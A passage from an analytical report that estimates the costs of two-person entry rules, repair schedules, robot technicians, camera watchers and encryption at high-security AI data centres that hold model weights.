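With a weekly window, a server that fails at a random time waits 3.5 days on average. At 12.5 failures a day, that leaves about 44 more servers idle. For the 7.5 failures a day that go to the vendor, the server waits a second time, because a GPU board that comes back after four days sits on a shelf for three more until the next window. This second wait leaves another 22 servers idle.

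The table compares three schedules for all 48 daily visits under a task-level rule. Repairing the whole site in one eight-hour window would take 42 pairs, so the weekly plan opens different rooms on different days and needs six pairs a day.

| Repair schedule | Employees | Labor per year | Extra servers idle | Cost of idle servers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At any hour, three pairs on shift | 30 | $3.6 million | None | None | $3.6 million |
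| One eight-hour shift a day, seven pairs | 23 | $2.8 million | 6 | $1.2 million | $4.0 million |
| One window a week for each room, six pairs a day | 20 | $2.4 million | 66 | $13.9 million | $16.3 million |

The weekly schedule would also need about 130 spares instead of 60. The daily schedule looks much better. It costs about $400,000 a year more than round-the-clock repair, but needs seven fewer cleared people and no night shift. A company that can't fill its night posts would probably choose the daily schedule and keep a pair on call for faults that stop a large job.

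Weekly repair is cheaper than keeping a pair on duty at all hours at sites with fewer than roughly 1,000 servers. With 1,000 servers and one failure a day, a weekly window would idle about five extra servers, costing $1.1 million a year, compared with $1.2 million for the pair.

Better software can reduce visits without making servers wait. At Facebook in April 2018, automated repair fixed 99.7% of failures in rack switches and 75% of those in core network devices, according to *Large Scale Studies of Memory, Storage, and Network Failures* (2019). Software can also help technicians bring the right part. *HardwareDx* (2026) describes a system that diagnoses machines with more than 100 replaceable parts each, taking into account repairs already tried. If one in five vendor repairs at the example site fixed the wrong component and the server had to go back for another repair, the repeat repairs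 would keep about seven servers out of service, at a cost of $1.5 million a year. Better diagnosis could therefore be worth more than the labor it saves.

### The internet's root key

Operators of the internet's root key have made entries rare enough that the second person costs almost nothing. The key sits at the top of the Domain Name System, which turns web names into network addresses, and its signatures let computers check that the answers are genuine. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Personnel Security Policy* (2025) lists two-person integrity and dual occupancy (a room holds either nobody or at least two people) among the concepts that depend on careful vetting. Contractors who haven't passed a background check may enter only if vetted staff escort and directly supervise them at all times. The operator repeats background checks at least every five years, while the SL5 draft sets an interval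 of 13 months.

Staff use the key in about four scheduled ceremonies a year. They sign enough material at each one to last for months, so nobody has to enter between ceremonies just to sign more. If each ceremony took eight hours, the second person would spend 32 hours a year in the room, which would cost about $2,200 at the example site's technician rate. That overstates the added cost, because a ceremony would need an administrator, witnesses and people to open the safes anyway.

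Staff can do some work in a GPU hall in advance, such as loading a new model's encryption keys or inspecting hardware, but not repairs. The jobs they can do in advance account for few of the unplanned visits that determine how many staff the hall needs.

### Robots

Several large operators are testing robots for hands-on work, though most robots inside server rooms were still in trials in autumn 2026. TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026), which relays WIRED interviews, gives the most detail. *Meta prova i robot nei data center* (Bai, 2026) adds that some Meta sites already use a simple device for pressing power buttons. Microsoft's *CRAFT* describes a research team's robots, and GeekWire reported on Amazon's use of Molg's robots.

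| Operator | Task | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Swapping network cables (Watney robots) | On trial since June 2025, supervised and slower than people |
| Meta | Cutting and restoring server power (Kinova arm) | On trial |
| Meta | Reseating components (ABB robots) | On trial in Ohio |
| Meta | Pressing power buttons on small machines | In use |
| Microsoft | Removing and replacing every connector on a GB200 switch | Research demonstration |
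| Amazon | Dismantling used hardware | In use at logistics hubs, outside the server rooms |

A Meta worker estimated that a successful cable robot could take over up to 80% of the work in some roles. But Meta has acknowledged internally that its robots can't handle the dense cabling of NVIDIA's GB300 systems, the kind of machine a large AI site would install. Bai reports that robots in earlier industry trials sometimes crushed servers while attempting simple tasks.

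None of these operators has published a numerical success rate, and Microsoft claims only a "high success rate" for its connector work. In *Contact Harness* (2026), a robot controlled by an AI agent failed to insert a connector in 14 of 150 laboratory trials, a success rate of 91%. Small plugs slipped between its fingers, and the smallest took up too few pixels for the agent to see whether they had jammed. At that success rate for each cable, a robot reconnecting eight cables would finish without a failed insertion 46% of the time. Retries would help, but a failed insertion can damage the port.

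Fiber cleaning is a more promising first job for robots. It accounts for 20 of the 42 daily visits in the busier estimate from the failure logs. *Industrial Dexterity Benchmark* (2026) includes a standard cleaning test in which a robot must unplug a fiber cable, brush the end on a cleaning pad and put it back in the same port without compromising any other cable's connection. If robots did all the cleaning, people would make 22 visits a day. The Erlang formula gives two pairs the same 16-minute wait at that load as three pairs at 42 visits, so the site could drop one pair and save $1.2 million a year.

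Robots also break down. TechRepublic reports that Meta's inventory robots lose time to recharging and can get into difficulty with corners and cables, and that workers have to move some machines between buildings by hand. The most thorough plan for robot upkeep comes from designs for data centers in space, where no technician is nearby. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) proposes spare robots, arms that can repair other robots, and human intervention only when everything else has failed. If a site needs k working robots out of n, and each works a fraction a of the time, the chance of having enough is

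$$A = \sum_{j=k}^{n} \binom{n}{j} a^{j}(1-a)^{n-j}$$

If four robots each work 95% of the time, the chance that at least two are working is 99.95%. According to the paper, this figure is optimistic because a software bug or a power fault could stop all four at once.

On the ground, robot upkeep probably wouldn't bring many people back into the rooms. A robot that works 95% of the time and takes a day to repair breaks down about every 20 days. With two robots in each of eight rooms, the site would have 0.8 breakdowns a day, compared with 48 visits a day now. Repairs could wait for the day shift because each room would have a second robot, so the site wouldn't need a pair of people standing by. The robot maker's engineer would need an escort like any other vendor.

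The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues creates a further obstacle by requiring all equipment in a Red Zone to be hardwired and permitting no wireless devices. A battery-powered mobile robot couldn't take instructions by radio, and one that carried its own software would still have to pass through the double doors to reach another room. A fixed arm on a rail, with a cable for power and data, would fit the rule better. It would be easier to build into a new hall than to add to an old one.

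The wireless ban also affects patrol robots, which some sites use to look for heat, leaks and intruders. Jacobs reports in *Data centers are turning to $200,000 robot dogs to guard the facilities* that Boston Dynamics charges $175,000 to $300,000 for one and says most customers recover the cost within 18 months. If guards spent five minutes an hour in each of the example site's eight rooms, sending a second guard along would cost about $330,000 a year at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rate. A robot could pay for itself in about a year if the rule allowed it inside, but fixed cameras and leak sensors would do much of the same work without a radio.

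### A second person on camera

Under a task-level rule with four technicians on shift, the example site could add one person watching by camera instead of four partners. That post would cost $600,000 a year, compared with $2.4 million for four more technicians, and the average wait for a repair would stay at five minutes.

The watcher would have two repairs on screen on average and sometimes four. If nobody can follow more than two at once, the site needs two watchers, at $1.2 million. The plan with three pairs costs the same but has a 27-minute wait.

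A camera above the aisle mostly shows the technician's back. To see inside an open server, a remote watcher would need a camera on the technician's head or a movable one at the rack, connected by cable because of the wireless ban. The watcher could speak over an intercom and call the guards, who might take up to five minutes to arrive. A Lawfare article argued that a technician with regular access could easily get around cameras and keycard doors, but it was discussing shared colocation buildings, where a tenant may have much less control over the cameras than at a dedicated site.

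Most two-person rules would probably not accept the arrangement.

| Rule | Would a watcher on camera count? |
|---|---|
| SL5 draft | Probably not, since two people must be "present" |
| RAND's level 5 | Doubtful, since staff must have other authorized people with them |
| US government no-lone zone | No, both people must be in the space |
| Root key facilities | No, if two people must occupy the room |
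| Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2012 proposal | Possibly for handling material, where other monitoring could replace the pair |
| A company's own task-level rule | Yes, if the company writes it that way |

### Shrinking the protected area

An operator can also change which rooms the rule covers. The simplest step is to put breakers, pumps and backup batteries in galleries outside the server halls, so that only pipes and power lines cross the wall. Facilities engineers could then work alone on most of what they maintain.

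This moves equipment out of the two-person area, but the site still has to protect it. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) points out that saboteurs can stop a data center by reaching its water and energy systems. Someone alone in a pump room could halt a training run, even though they can't copy the weights from there. The SL5 draft lists availability as an objective, so a company might well want two-person entry or stronger guarding for these areas too.

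Network gear is harder to move out of Red Zones, because any room that holds switches on the protected network must be a Red Zone. Putting the switches in a separate room could even add visits made only for them.

Keeping the weights in fewer rooms saves more. According to a RAND study of algorithmic secrets, weights are easier to confine than such secrets because they can sit on a limited set of secured servers. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart said that developers still sometimes kept weights on researchers' own machines, but that she expected this to decline until only data centers held them. The SL5 draft goes further and moves AI-run research experiments out of the Weight Enclaves.

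Suppose 2,000 of the example site's 12,500 servers were in enclaves. They would need about eight visits a day, which one pair could handle with an average wait of 28 minutes. Three technicians working alone could cover the other 10,500 servers with an average wait of 14 minutes. That makes five people on shift, one more than with no rule. The rule would therefore add $600,000 a year, instead of $1.2 million, for a similar wait inside the enclaves.

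The draft doesn't allow this saving yet, because its entry control covers whole Red Zones. The Task Force could narrow it to the enclaves without changing the network design. That would mainly help sites that run or fine-tune finished models, since a large training run spreads the weights across most of the site.

RAND's design for secure inference data centers is for a smaller site with a narrower job. It divides the system into strictly separated parts, uses data diodes (links that physically carry data in only one direction), and checks the most sensitive components with mathematical proofs. The software is fixed and has few features. Such a site would need fewer changes than a research cluster, so restricted physical access would be easier to tolerate, and a broken server would interrupt only the requests it was serving. If the site had 1,000 servers or fewer, a weekly repair window would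 cost less than a dedicated pair, so RAND's suggested pilot projects would be a natural place to try a weekly window.

Encryption could in principle remove the need for a second person by making the weights useless to anyone at the rack. Some of NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs encrypt data moving between processors and isolate each customer's work. NVIDIA's *Hardware Infrastructure* claims that this protects against system administrators and malicious insiders at nearly the same speed as unencrypted operation. But Thiergart and colleagues note that manufacturers' threat models for these features leave out physical attacks, which a technician with tools and time at an open server could attempt. The draft calls for tamper protection around the processor cores and memory, where data is unencrypted during computation, but warns that such features take years to develop.

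Renting the example site's GPUs for a year at $3 an hour each would cost $2.6 billion, so if encryption reduced throughput by 0.1%, the loss would be $2.6 million, more than the most expensive staffing plan. An SL5 site would have to accept that loss anyway, because the draft requires both encryption and pairs. A company outside the SL5 scheme that is choosing between the two should measure the slowdown on its own training jobs before it counts on saving labor.

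### People or machines

Keeping people out of the room has benefits beyond lower wages. Technicians who never enter can't pull the wrong cable, and Natick's low failure rate suggests that avoiding such mistakes may improve reliability. A site that needs fewer cleared people is also easier to staff. Bai quotes an executive at the chip maker Analog Devices who said that customers want robots partly so they can run their halls hotter and in the dark. At a large site, the savings on cooling could easily exceed the savings on second technicians.

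But these benefits depend on robots that can do nearly all the work. If people still have to enter for the hardest 10% of repairs, the hall still needs lights and tolerable temperatures, and the site needs cleared staff nearby.

Two-person entry requires no new technology, and the added staff cost little compared with the building. ACS's *Meta's robots threaten data centre jobs* cites an estimate that a large, efficient AI data center creates one permanent job for every $33 million invested. At $120,000 a person, doubling the permanent staff would cost less than 0.4% of the investment per year. Vetting the additional staff takes time, but a company can start now.

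The rule alone justifies only a modest automation budget. If robots eliminated the $2.4 million annual cost of the most expensive staffing plan for five years, the saving would be worth about $9.8 million today at a 7% discount rate, or $1.2 million for each of eight rooms. That would have to cover the robots, their upkeep and the work of making them acceptable inside a Red Zone. Operators like Meta are developing robots to reduce repair labor everywhere, so a protected site could wait and buy a proven one. When it builds the hall, it would still need to leave space for rails and put the pumps and breakers outside the wall, because both are expensive to change later.
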